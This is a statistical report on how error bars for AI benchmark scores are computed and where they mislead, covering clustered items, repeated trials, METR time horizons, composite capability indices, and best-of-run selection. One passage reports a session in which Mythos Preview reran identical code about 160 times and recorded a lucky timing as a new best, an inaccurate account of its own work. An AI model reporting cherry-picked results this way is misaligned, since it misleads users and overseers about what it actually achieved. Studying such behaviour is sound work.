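| Snorkel AI | Terminal-Bench-Science | 40.0% | 3 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

The leaderboard's 3.8-point error bar for Terminal-Bench 4.0 is almost exactly 1.96 times the fixed-item error. The item-sampling errors of all four results are nearly the same, because each result is based on 66 or 70 tasks. A reader who compared only the printed error bars would think Anthropic had measured performance on Terminal-Bench 4.0 about twice as precisely as on Terminal-Bench-Science.

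The earlier Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard had 89 tasks, and its suggested command runs each task five times. Its 17 error bars are between 1.1 and 1.7 points, all narrower than the pooled-trial standard error. They would fit fixed-item standard errors if about 40% of the variance lay within tasks for the typical model (own arithmetic). If they are fixed-item standard errors, the bars in version 4.0 are wider mainly because they show 95% intervals.

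Wang criticises the confidence intervals in the original Terminal-Bench paper for covering only the randomness of the attempts. Wang considers this appropriate only when the particular questions matter in themselves, as in a driving test with a published list of questions or an attempt to solve famous open problems.

### Comparing scores on the same items

Fixed-item errors are the right choice for checking whether two scores on the same tasks differ by more than chance. Fable 5.1's two scores on Terminal-Bench-Science are 12.6 points apart. Both tests used the benchmark's 70 tasks, so the choice of tasks cannot explain the gap. The gap is 3.3 standard errors even with pooled-trial errors, which are upper limits for the same tasks (own arithmetic, assuming that the tasks had not changed). With item-sampling errors, it is a borderline 1.9 or so, because those errors include variation from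 the choice of tasks. A difference in the test setup is a more likely cause of the gap than luck.

The gap between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is smaller, at 5.1 points. It is slightly more than two pooled-trial standard errors, so it is also unlikely to be due to chance on these tasks. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and the safeguards may have stopped Fable 5.1 on a few tasks. The gap on other tasks would depend on how many of them trigger the safeguards, which the standard errors don't measure.

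Repeated trials are especially useful for comparing two models on the same items. An item that is hard for both models lowers both scores, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out of the difference between them, but the randomness of the attempts does not. Wang measured both sources of uncertainty for many model pairs and found that randomness in the attempts usually contributed more to the uncertainty of the difference than the choice of questions did.

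On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per question, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half that from the attempts. In a comparison of two training runs that started from the same model, tested on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the tasks was about one sixth of that from the attempts. Averaging 36 attempts per task would reduce the standard error of the difference between the runs' scores to about a quarter of its original size. Repeated attempts could not reduce the standard error of a single model's score that far if half of the variance lay between tasks.

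Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them, a comparison that ignores the fact that both attempted the same problems needs a gap of 11 points for statistical significance at the 5% level. Matching the results problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and so does averaging many attempts without matching. Doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points. Matching requires results for each item, which system cards rarely contain.

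Wang offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the scores. If each model made one attempt per item, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is usually close to the standard error of one model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of items. The formula for separate samples would give a standard error about 1.4 times as large. The rule comes from tests with right-or-wrong answers and models of similar ability, and it works less well on multiple-choice tests when the models are close to guessing.

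### Repeated grading is not a repeated trial

A repetition count in a system card may count gradings rather than the model's attempts. For DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks, Anthropic used another model to grade each written report five times and averaged the grades. This reduces the effect of the grader's randomness, but all five grades are for the same report. Treating the gradings as 500 independent results would make the error bar far too narrow, and a bootstrap that resamples only the gradings would leave out the randomness in the model's writing and the choice of tasks.

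## Items that come in groups

Results can be related even when a model attempts every item only once. A reading test may have 16 questions about one passage, a multilingual test may include one problem in ten languages, and a safety test may use ten conversations generated from one scenario. A model that misreads the passage will probably get several of the questions wrong, and one that can't solve a problem in English is unlikely to solve it in Korean. A few results from such a group partly predict the rest, so the rest add less information than results on unrelated items would. Repeated trials are a special case, in which all the results in a group come from one item.

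In the extreme case, a model might solve each of 250 problems either in all ten languages or in none. The test would then produce 2,500 results but only 250 independent measurements of the model's skill at mathematics.

### The clustered standard error

A clustered standard error allows for this by working with whole groups. For each group, take the number of passes and subtract the number that the overall pass rate would predict. If d is that difference and n is the total number of items, then

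clustered standard error = √(sum of d² over all groups)/n.

Miller instead writes the formula as the ordinary variance plus a term for every pair of results in the same group. The two versions agree except for a negligible small-sample correction.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the questions come from 20 passages with five questions each. At the overall pass rate, each passage would have four correct answers. The binomial standard error is 4 points however the 80 correct answers are distributed across passages, but the clustered standard error depends on how far each passage's count is from four (own arithmetic).

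| Correct answers per passage | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|
| 4 on every passage | 0 |
| 5 on ten passages, 4 on five, 2 on five | 5.5 |
| 5 on sixteen passages, 0 on four | 8.9 |

In the last row, the model answers either all of a passage's questions correctly or none of them, so the standard error is the same as for 20 single questions with 16 correct answers.

The clustered standard error is a kind of item-sampling error that describes how much the score would vary with new passages. If the developer gave the model the same 100 questions again, the grouping would not affect how much the score varied between runs, because each attempt is an independent random draw, even when questions share a passage.

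### The design effect

Readers of a system card rarely have the results for each group, but they can still estimate how much grouping widens an error bar. To do so, they need the group size m and the intraclass correlation ρ, which measures how similar the results within a group are.

Each pass-or-fail result has a variance of p(1 − p), and two results from the same group have a covariance of ρ × p(1 − p). Every result shares its group with m − 1 others, so the variance of the total number of passes is

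n × p(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The last factor is the design effect, the actual variance divided by the variance the results would have if they were independent. Grouping multiplies the standard error by the square root of the design effect. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

If the within-group correlation ρ is between 0 and 1 and every group has m items, the design effect is between 1 and m, so the correct error bar is between 1 and √m times as wide as the binomial one. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has three questions per protocol, so its correct bar is at most about 1.7 times as wide. The rule is easier to apply in reverse, by computing the sample size that a reported bar implies. If grouping is the only reason the bar is wider than the binomial one, that sample size must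 be between the number of groups and the number of items.

When groups differ in size, the m in the formula should be the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the number of items, which is larger than the average group size. For example, nine passages with 5 questions each and one with 55 have an average of 10 questions, but m is 32.5.

Scores within a group can also be negatively correlated. Anthropic uses the bias test BBQ, which pairs ambiguous questions with versions that give enough context for a definite answer. The correct answer to the ambiguous version is "unknown". A model that always answered "unknown" would get one question right in every pair, so its average over both versions would be 50% for any selection of pairs. The correlation would be −1 and the design effect zero. Anthropic reports the two versions separately, so this correlation doesn't affect the error bar on either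 score.

If a report prints an error bar and the group size, a reader can work out the correlation in three steps:

1. Calculate the binomial standard error from the score and the number of items.
2. Divide the printed standard error by it and square the result. This is the design effect D.
3. Calculate ρ = (D − 1)/(m − 1).

### How large the effect is on real tests

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests with several questions per passage, and MGSM has 250 problems, each in ten languages. The last three columns are this report's own calculations, which assume that the groups in each test are the same size.

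| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio | Design effect | ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.54 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.09 | 2,890 |

For MGSM, the ratio of 1.88 gives a design effect of 1.88², or about 3.5, and a correlation of 2.53/9, or 0.28. The ten versions of a problem therefore give about as much information as three independent problems. The correlation is moderate even though the versions ask the same mathematical question, presumably in part because the models read some languages better than others.

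RACE-H has far fewer questions than DROP but is almost three times as informative. Its groups are smaller, averaging 3.3 questions instead of 16.4, and its results within a passage are less correlated. Group size alone makes a considerable difference, because even RACE-H's low correlation would give a design effect of 2.4 if its groups were as large as DROP's. The estimated correlation of 0.54 for DROP is probably too high, since its passages are unlikely to have equal numbers of questions.

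These correlations come from three tests on one company's models from 2024, so they are only rough guides for other evaluations. But they show that the correction can range from negligible to a factor of three, and that the number of questions does not indicate how large it will be.

Grouping can also change whether a difference is statistically significant. In Miller's invented comparison, Galleon scores 2.7 points below Dreadnought on MGSM. The standard error of the difference is 1.7 points after allowing for the language groups, so the gap is not significant. With the ordinary standard errors and the same correlation between the models, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, and the gap would look significant (own arithmetic). A reader who applied the binomial formula to Galleon's clustered standard error of 1.6 points would infer between 680 and 780 questions and might conclude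 that most of the test was missing.

### Sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each

Anthropic introduced a test of influence operations in the card for Claude Fable 5.1. It has 16 scenarios, such as profiling dissidents or creating networks of fictitious citizens, with ten conversations per scenario. Policy experts describe a simulated user's persona, aims and tactics. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user and gradually reveals the deceptive purpose. The ten conversations differ, but they share a persona, an aim and tactics, so if the tactics work on the model, they will probably work in several of the ten.

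Anthropic shows the results only in a chart, so the table below assumes that a model responded appropriately in 90% of the 160 conversations. It gives the half-widths of 95% confidence intervals for generalizing to new scenarios of the same kind and to new conversations from the same 16 scenarios (own arithmetic).

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Half-width, new scenarios | Half-width, same scenarios |
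|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 160 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 43 | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 16 | 14.7 | 0 |

A correlation of 0.3, close to the one for MGSM, nearly doubles the half-width for new scenarios. The last row is a limiting case in which each scenario passes or fails as a whole, so a score of exactly 90% is impossible, and the nearest possible scores are 87.5% and 93.75%. Its interval would also extend above 100%, a sign that the normal approximation is poor with so few groups. Even at a correlation of 0.3, replacing 1.96 with 2.13, the t multiplier for 16 groups, would increase the half-width from 8.9 to 9.7 points.

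More conversations per scenario would narrow the error bar only slightly. Anthropic combines results with thinking on and off for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, so these models should have 320 conversations from the same 16 scenarios. At a correlation of 0.3, the half-width would fall only from 8.9 to 8.5 points, whereas under the binomial formula it would fall from 4.6 to 3.3 (own arithmetic, assuming the same correlation within and between settings). Doubling the number of scenarios instead would reduce the half-width to 6.3 points.

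Anthropic's other multi-turn results suggest that its error bars do not account for the grouping of conversations by scenario. The test of election-related misuse has a similar design, with 12 scenarios and ten conversations each, and its nine printed error bars all match the binomial formula. Mythos 5.1, for example, scored 90% (± 5%) on the API. For a clustered error bar to round to 5, the correlation between conversations in the same scenario would have to be about 0.01 or less, whereas a correlation of 0.3 would have given ± 10 (own arithmetic). Conversations built from the same description are unlikely to be so weakly correlated. A clustered error estimated from only 12 scenarios would also typically be off by about a fifth, so all nine would be very unlikely to match the binomial value by chance.

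The printed bars may still be reasonable for new conversations from the same scenarios, for which the binomial formula gives an upper limit. They are probably too narrow as a measure of how the model handles election misuse in general. (Grouping by language may also explain the unusually wide bar on Fable 5.1's harmful-request score.)

### Which groups to count

Items in an evaluation can be grouped in more than one way. Anthropic's test of political even-handedness has 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine types of task, so each pair belongs to a topic group of nine pairs and a task group of 150. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% on the API and Mythos 5 scored 94.9%, and Anthropic attributes the improvement to humorous stories and requests to persuade the user. If those are two of the nine task types, the score on each must have risen by about 15 points while the other seven barely changed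 (own arithmetic, assuming equal numbers of pairs per type).

Even a weak correlation matters in groups as large as 150. A correlation of 0.02 within task types would give a design effect of 4 and double the error bar. This calculation treats the nine task types as a sample from many possible types. If a developer chose them because they are the ones that matter, they are a fixed list, and only the topics should count as groups. The MGSM calculation treats the 250 problems as a sample and the ten languages as fixed. An interval for performance in other languages would also have to account for the choice of languages, and ten is a small sample.

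The same choice determines what the developer resamples in a bootstrap. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a 2026 paper on agents that operate computer programs, proposes keeping the set of apps fixed and, within each app, resampling scenarios, then variations of the environment, then attempts.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole groups with their contents, from the hierarchical bootstrap, which also redraws within each group. The extra redrawing widens the interval, as it does with repeated runs. For 16 scenarios with ten conversations each and a correlation of 0.3, the hierarchical interval would be about 8% wider (own arithmetic). A gap of that size between a reported error bar and a recomputed one may therefore reflect a difference in method.

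### METR's time horizons

METR publishes intervals for a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. A binomial formula can't reproduce these intervals.

In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model makes six attempts at every task, for a total of about 1,000 runs. METR then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve for the probability of success at each task length and finds the task length at which that probability is 50%.

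Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR corrects for grouping twice. As METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions, each task has a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore has four times the total weight of a single task, not 16 times. For the interval, METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap with three levels:

1. Draw task families at random, with replacement.
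2. Draw tasks within each of those families.
3. Draw attempts within each of those tasks.

METR then recalculates the weights, fits the curve again and records the new horizon. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval.

In a January post on the method's limitations, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width to a shortage of very long tasks and to a benchmark that the best models have nearly saturated. Human completion times for the long tasks are also more often guessed than measured.

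Both intervals are lopsided. The upper end for Opus 4.6 is 5.5 times the estimate, and the lower end is the estimate divided by 2.3 (own arithmetic). In May, METR added a warning to its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Most of the Opus 4.6 interval is above 16 hours. The full title of METR's November 20 capability update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

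A binomial formula with 1,000 runs gives a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points for the overall pass rate. Converting an error in the pass rate into hours requires the slope of the curve of success rate against task length. If a model's success rate falls by 10 points each time the task length doubles, an error of 5 points moves the horizon by half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4. If the rate falls by 5 points per doubling, the same error doubles or halves the horizon (own arithmetic, treating the curve as a straight line near the crossing). The slope is also uncertain, and when few tasks are longer than the horizon, the data do little to limit the upper end of the horizon estimate.

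The 1,000 runs are also far from independent. METR reports that GPT-5, whose time horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long and always failed on another third. Taken at face value, this means that six attempts at such a task carry at most as much information as about 1.4 independent results (own arithmetic, assuming an overall pass rate of 50%).

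To check METR's intervals, a reader needs the result of every attempt, each task's family and human completion time, the weights and the fitting procedure. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so a reader can rerun the calculation, which is a much stronger check than comparing an error bar with a sample size. The results depend on the version used, because on March 3, 2026, METR corrected a fitting error that had affected its measurements.

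METR's intervals treat the human completion times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) accounts for the uncertainty in these times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and finds that the intervals become 14% wider. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's averages omit, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate at which horizons double changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

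Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A bootstrap would not reveal this if every refit made the same assumption.

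### Hierarchical models

A statistician can model the groups directly instead of correcting a standard error for grouping. A hierarchical model gives each group its own pass rate and assumes that these rates come from a common distribution. It estimates the rates and the distribution together, so the estimate for a group with little data also draws on data from the other groups.

*HiBayES*, a paper and software package from the UK AI Security Institute (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), proposes this approach. The paper reports tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. Its statistical model estimates a pass rate of 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%).

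Luettgau and colleagues report that ordinary standard errors are much narrower than these intervals and could lead to overconfidence. For the two separate domains, the difference arises mostly because they compare one standard error with a 95% interval. The ordinary 95% intervals are 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, almost the same as the model's (own arithmetic). With more than a thousand items in each domain, borrowing information adds little to the model's estimates.

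The average over all 8,025 items is about 78%, because most items test reasoning, and its ordinary standard error is 0.5 points (own arithmetic). The hierarchical model instead puts the overall score midway between the two domain scores, with an interval that spans both. It treats the domains as a sample of two, which is too few to show much about an AI model's general performance.

Luettgau and colleagues also analysed 11,650 results from GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task under each setting. On most tasks, the models either always passed or always failed. A beta-binomial model, which lets success rates vary from task to task, fitted these results better than a binomial one. The spread of those rates depends on a parameter φ, and the intraclass correlation is 1/(φ + 1). Wang's model from the discussion of repeated runs sets φ = 1, which gives a correlation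 of 0.5.

A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares hierarchical models with ordinary intervals, a bootstrap over items and a cluster bootstrap. Methods that ignored grouping gave biased estimates that could show differences between models where none existed. The cluster bootstrap accounted for grouping, but its estimates changed considerably with the amount of data. On an agentic benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

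NIST applied a related method, the generalized linear mixed model, to 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On GPQA-Diamond, it produced estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages but with narrower intervals, so hierarchical models do not always widen error bars. The gain in precision depends on additional assumptions about the data, some of which an evaluator can test.

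The NIST model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on both of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and one with logical arguments. On the table task, their results were more consistent on each question but differed more between questions. With equal numbers of questions and attempts, the pooled-trial formula would give both tasks the same error bar, although the table task's score would vary more with new questions and less with repeated runs.

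## Averages over benchmarks, composite indices and selected runs

Besides single pass rates, developers publish scores that average over categories, count only the best of several attempts, or combine dozens of benchmarks into one index. Each of these scores has its own standard error, and the binomial formula can give an error bar several times too narrow.

### Averages over categories

Suppose a test has 1,000 items in three categories of very different sizes. The pooled rate counts every item equally. An equal-weight average takes the pass rate in each category and then averages the rates, so a small category counts as much as a large one. The variance of an average of C independent rates is the sum of their variances divided by C². For categories with nᵢ items and pass rates pᵢ,

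equal-weight standard error = √(sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ)/C.

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration, and the standard errors are in percentage points.

| Category | Items | Pass rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 900 | 90% | 1.0 |
| Medium | 80 | 60% | 5.5 |
| Small | 20 | 30% | 10.2 |
| Pooled rate | 1,000 | 86.4% | 1.1 |
| Equal-weight average | 1,000 | 60.0% | 3.9 |

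The small category has 2% of the items but contributes 77% of the variance of the equal-weight average. A reader who put a score of 60% and 1,000 items into the binomial formula would get a standard error of 1.5 points. A reader who worked backward from the correct standard error of 3.9 points would infer about 160 items and might suspect that most of the test was missing.

If all categories have the same number of items, the average over categories equals the average over items, and the binomial formula gives an upper limit on the standard error, but only if the categories don't share items. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports an average of 94.0% over 42 languages on a translated version of the knowledge test MMLU, from a single trial. If the test contained all 14,042 questions in every language, the binomial standard error would be 0.03 points. If the model got each question either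 right in every language or wrong in every language, the correct standard error would be 0.20 points (own arithmetic).

### Best-of-k and majority-vote scores

Many benchmarks report pass@k, the share of items that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Others report the share it solves in all k attempts, or the share on which its most common answer is right. If a developer makes exactly k attempts at each item, every item produces one pass or fail under any of these rules. For a score s over n items,

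item-sampling standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n).

The formula for the error bar does not include the number of attempts. In Irregular's test, GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of 10 challenges at least once, so the sample size is ten, however many times the model tried each challenge.

The fixed-item standard error depends on qᵢ, the chance that item i passes under the scoring rule. If the model solves the item with probability p on a single attempt, qᵢ is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ under pass@k and pᵏ under the all-k rule. For a majority vote with an odd k and only one possible wrong answer, qᵢ is the binomial probability of more than k/2 successes. The fixed-item standard error for n items is then √(average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/n).

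The table uses the earlier example of 50 items with a 90% chance of success and 50 with a 30% chance, now with five attempts at each item. The figures are this report's own calculations, in percentage points.

| Score | Value | Fixed-item | Item-sampling | Binomial formula with 500 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five attempts | 60.0% | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| At least one of five | 91.6% | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
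| Majority of five | 57.7% | 2.7 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| All five | 29.6% | 3.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 |

In the last three rows, using 500 trials as the sample size makes the item-sampling error too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. A majority vote has a larger item-sampling error than the plain average of the same attempts because it turns most items into near-certain passes or failures, much as a temperature of zero does.

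Some developers make more attempts than k, say m, and estimate pass@k as the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the m include a success. With c successes on an item, its score is

1 − (ways to choose k of the m − c failures)/(ways to choose k of all m attempts).

These scores are fractions, so the binomial formula gives only an upper limit, as it does for partial credit.

When a report gives several of these scores for the same trials, readers can work out how many tasks had each number of successes. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 three times on each of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a test of using office and web applications. The model succeeded in 77.8% of trials, solved 81.5% of the tasks at least once and solved 73.1% all three times. These percentages correspond to 252 of 324 trials, 88 tasks and 79 tasks. The 79 tasks account for 237 successes, so the remaining 15 came from nine tasks.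 Six of those nine must have had two successes and three must have had one. The other 20 tasks had none.

A reader can use that distribution to calculate standard errors that usually require the developer's records. For the average success rate, the fixed-item error is 0.9 points, the pooled-trial error is 2.3 and the item-sampling error is 3.8. The item-sampling error is 3.7 points for solving a task at least once and 4.3 for solving it every time (own arithmetic). Only about 16% of the variance comes from randomness between attempts, so more runs would do little to narrow the confidence interval for performance on new tasks.

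### The Anthropic capability index

A composite index is further removed from a pass rate. Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 161.98 on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. The index comes from a statistical model that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted to 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. It predicts the score of AI model m on benchmark b as

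score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare models that took different tests.

Anthropic's version draws on about 300 AI models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to the card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic computes the interval by refitting the statistical model 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and keeping the middle 95% of the results. Readers can't recompute the interval from a score and a count, but they can tell from the description of the procedure that the interval is probably too narrow for the uncertainty it seems to express.

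### Why an 80% subsample gives half the width

Two random sets of 80 benchmarks drawn from the same 100 share at least 60, so refits on them will differ less than fits on two new collections of benchmarks would. If every refit used all 100, the answer would never change and the interval would have zero width.

To find the size of the effect for a simple average, let n benchmarks be a random sample from a large population whose scores have variance σ², and let each subsample contain a fraction f of the n benchmarks.

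1. The average of all n benchmarks has a variance of σ²/n. This is the sampling variance that the interval should reflect.
2. The average of a subsample has a variance of σ²/(fn), since the subsample is itself a random sample of fn benchmarks.
3. The subsample average equals the full average plus a deviation. For any given set of n benchmarks, the deviations average zero over all possible subsamples, so they are uncorrelated with the full average and the variances add up.
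4. The variance of the deviation is therefore σ²/(fn) − σ²/n, which equals (σ²/n) × (1 − f)/f.

With f = 0.8, the factor (1 − f)/f is 0.25. The variance across the refits is therefore a quarter of the sampling variance, so an interval taken directly from them is half as wide as it should be. Subsamples of 50% would give the right width without a correction.

This procedure is the delete-d jackknife, which leaves d of the n observations out of each subsample. Its standard formula multiplies the variance of the recalculated values by (n − d)/d. When each subsample leaves out 20 of 100 benchmarks, the multiplier is 4, the inverse of the factor above.

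The correction is reliable only for some statistics. Shao and Wu (1989), in *A General Theory for Jackknife Variance Estimation*, proved that the corrected variance is consistent for sufficiently smooth statistics, meaning it approaches the right value as the sample grows. For less smooth statistics, such as the median, consistency also requires d to grow faster than √n. A fitted logistic curve responds smoothly to small changes in the data, so the capability index should be smooth enough. But Anthropic tracks only each model's highest-scoring combination of thinking and effort settings, and a maximum is not a smooth statistic.

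### How far the correction applies to the index

Doubling the distance to each end of the interval for Mythos 5.1 gives a range of 154.4 to 176.0 (own arithmetic). This range indicates scale only roughly and should not replace the printed interval.

The interval is lopsided, with its upper end 7.0 points above the estimate and its lower end only 3.8 below. Wu (1990) showed in *On the Asymptotic Properties of the Jackknife Histogram* that, for an average, the distribution of the recalculated values approaches a symmetric normal curve as the numbers of retained and deleted observations both grow. The lopsidedness suggests that the index is still far from that limit. It also makes the direction of the correction uncertain. Subsampling methods often use a refit's deviation from the estimate to approximate the estimate's deviation from the truth, which puts the long side of the interval at the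 bottom and makes the range 147.9 to 169.5 (own arithmetic).

The model's nonlinearity probably causes much of the asymmetry. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a slope of 0.21 for the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI. At that slope, a rise from 50% to 52% corresponds to 0.4 index points and a rise from 95% to 97% to 2.5 (own arithmetic). Small differences in score near the top of the scale therefore correspond to large differences in capability. Anthropic wrote that most benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview and few were hard enough to measure its capability precisely. The estimate can change a lot if a refit happens to leave out some of the hard ones.

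One hundred refits are also few for a 95% interval. Each end of the interval depends on the two or three most extreme refits and has a standard error of roughly a quarter of the refits' standard deviation, or about 14% of the half-width (own arithmetic, assuming a normal distribution). A developer could draw far more subsets, since there are 1.1 billion ways to omit 9 of 46 benchmarks. *The Efficiency and Consistency of Approximations to the Jackknife Variance Estimators* (1989) examines how to reduce the number of recalculations. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes about 10,000 refits per interval for its indices of specific skills.

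The table shows the printed intervals for three models. Anthropic fixes the score of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130. The last column divides the distance from 130 to each end of a model's interval by the distance from 130 to its estimate (own arithmetic). The n is presumably the number of benchmarks on which each model has a score.

| Model | n | Index | 95% interval | Ends relative to the estimate, measured from 130 |
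|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 46 | 161.98 | 158.20–169.00 | 0.88–1.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 160.73 | 157.35–167.11 | 0.89–1.21 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97 | 159.46 | 156.30–165.46 | 0.89–1.20 |

The ratios are almost the same for all three models. The interval for Mythos 5.1 is only 1.18 times as wide as the one for Mythos 5, which has twice as many benchmarks. It would be about 1.45 times as wide if each model's error came mainly from its own benchmarks. This is probably because each refit stretches or compresses the whole scale, which moves all recent models up or down together. Ho and colleagues point out that the data alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Epoch AI now fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which would prevent this stretching.

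If that explanation is right, the index can rank the models better than the overlapping intervals suggest. Stretching the scale by a factor of 0.88 to 1.22 would change Mythos 5.1's 1.25-point lead over Opus 5 only to between 1.1 and 1.5 points. Anthropic could settle the question by reporting the share of refits in which Mythos 5.1 scored higher.

Even a corrected interval would treat the benchmarks as independent draws from a population, but they are the ones Anthropic regularly tracks, and Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. Accounting for related benchmarks would widen the interval further, as accounting for related items does for a single test.

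### How much the best run gains

Selection affects a score in a different way, because it moves the score while leaving the bar almost unchanged. If a developer runs a model several times and publishes only the best result, that result will on average be too high even if every run was equally good. For k independent runs with normally distributed scores, the expected maximum lies above the mean by

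k × (integral of x φ(x) Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ over all x)

standard deviations, where φ is the normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below x. This comes to 0.56 standard deviations for two runs, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

The relevant standard deviation is between runs on the same items. It is 4 points for the model with an 80% chance of success on each of 100 tasks. The table, calculated for this report, shows how selection changes that model's published score.

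| Published result | Expected score | Binomial 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| One run chosen in advance | 80.0% | 7.8 |
| Best of 5 runs | 84.7% | 7.1 |
| Best of 10 runs | 86.2% | 6.8 |

The half-width shrinks slightly because the score is closer to 100%. A reader who recomputes the bar from the published score and 100 tasks gets the same half-width as the developer, so the bar passes the check. But the interval around the best of ten runs contains the true 80% only about 62% of the time (own arithmetic), which is below its nominal coverage.

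On small tests, reporting the best of several runs can raise a score by more than the gap between leading models. If half of the variance on Terminal-Bench 4.0 lies within tasks, single runs by a model that scores 56% have a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. The best of five runs would then be about 5 points too high, more than the 3.5 points that separate Fable 5.1 from Opus 5 (own arithmetic). Anthropic's scores on that test are averages over at least ten trials per task, which greatly reduces the potential inflation.

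A model can also select lucky results in its own work. Anthropic describes a session in which a user asked Mythos Preview to make a program faster. After it finished optimising, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, then recorded 7.473 as its new best, about two standard deviations below the median. The best of 160 equally good runs should beat the average by about 2.7 standard deviations (this report's calculation, assuming normally distributed times), so the record was not evidence of faster code.

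When the candidates differ in true quality, the winner's lead is partly merit and partly luck. If true scores and measurement errors are both normally distributed, with standard deviations τ and s, a share s²/(s² + τ²) of the winner's expected lead over the average is luck and would disappear in a fresh test.

### Selection that a recomputed bar can catch

A reported score and its error bar can suggest that a developer selected one run instead of averaging several. If a developer discloses ten runs over 100 items but reports 86% ± 6.8, the error bar matches a single run, since pooling all ten would give a 95% half-width of 2.2 points. This is not conclusive, because an item-sampling interval could also be that wide if the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails each item. The score can also be checked, since a single run always gives a whole percentage, while an average over ten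 such runs can fall on any tenth of a point. If five scores in the same table were ten-run averages, the probability that all five would be whole percentages to one decimal place by chance would be 1 in 100,000 (own arithmetic).

Even without error bars, scores can reveal that models were run a different number of times. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on 49 research mathematics problems with four runs each, and its score of 91.33% matches 179 correct answers out of 196. The card also quotes 65.99% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from the benchmark's public leaderboard. No whole number out of 196 gives that percentage, but 97 out of 147 does, which suggests three runs (own arithmetic). Three runs is acceptable, but under the pooled-trial formula the Gemini score's standard error is 3.9 points, compared with 3.4 for four runs.

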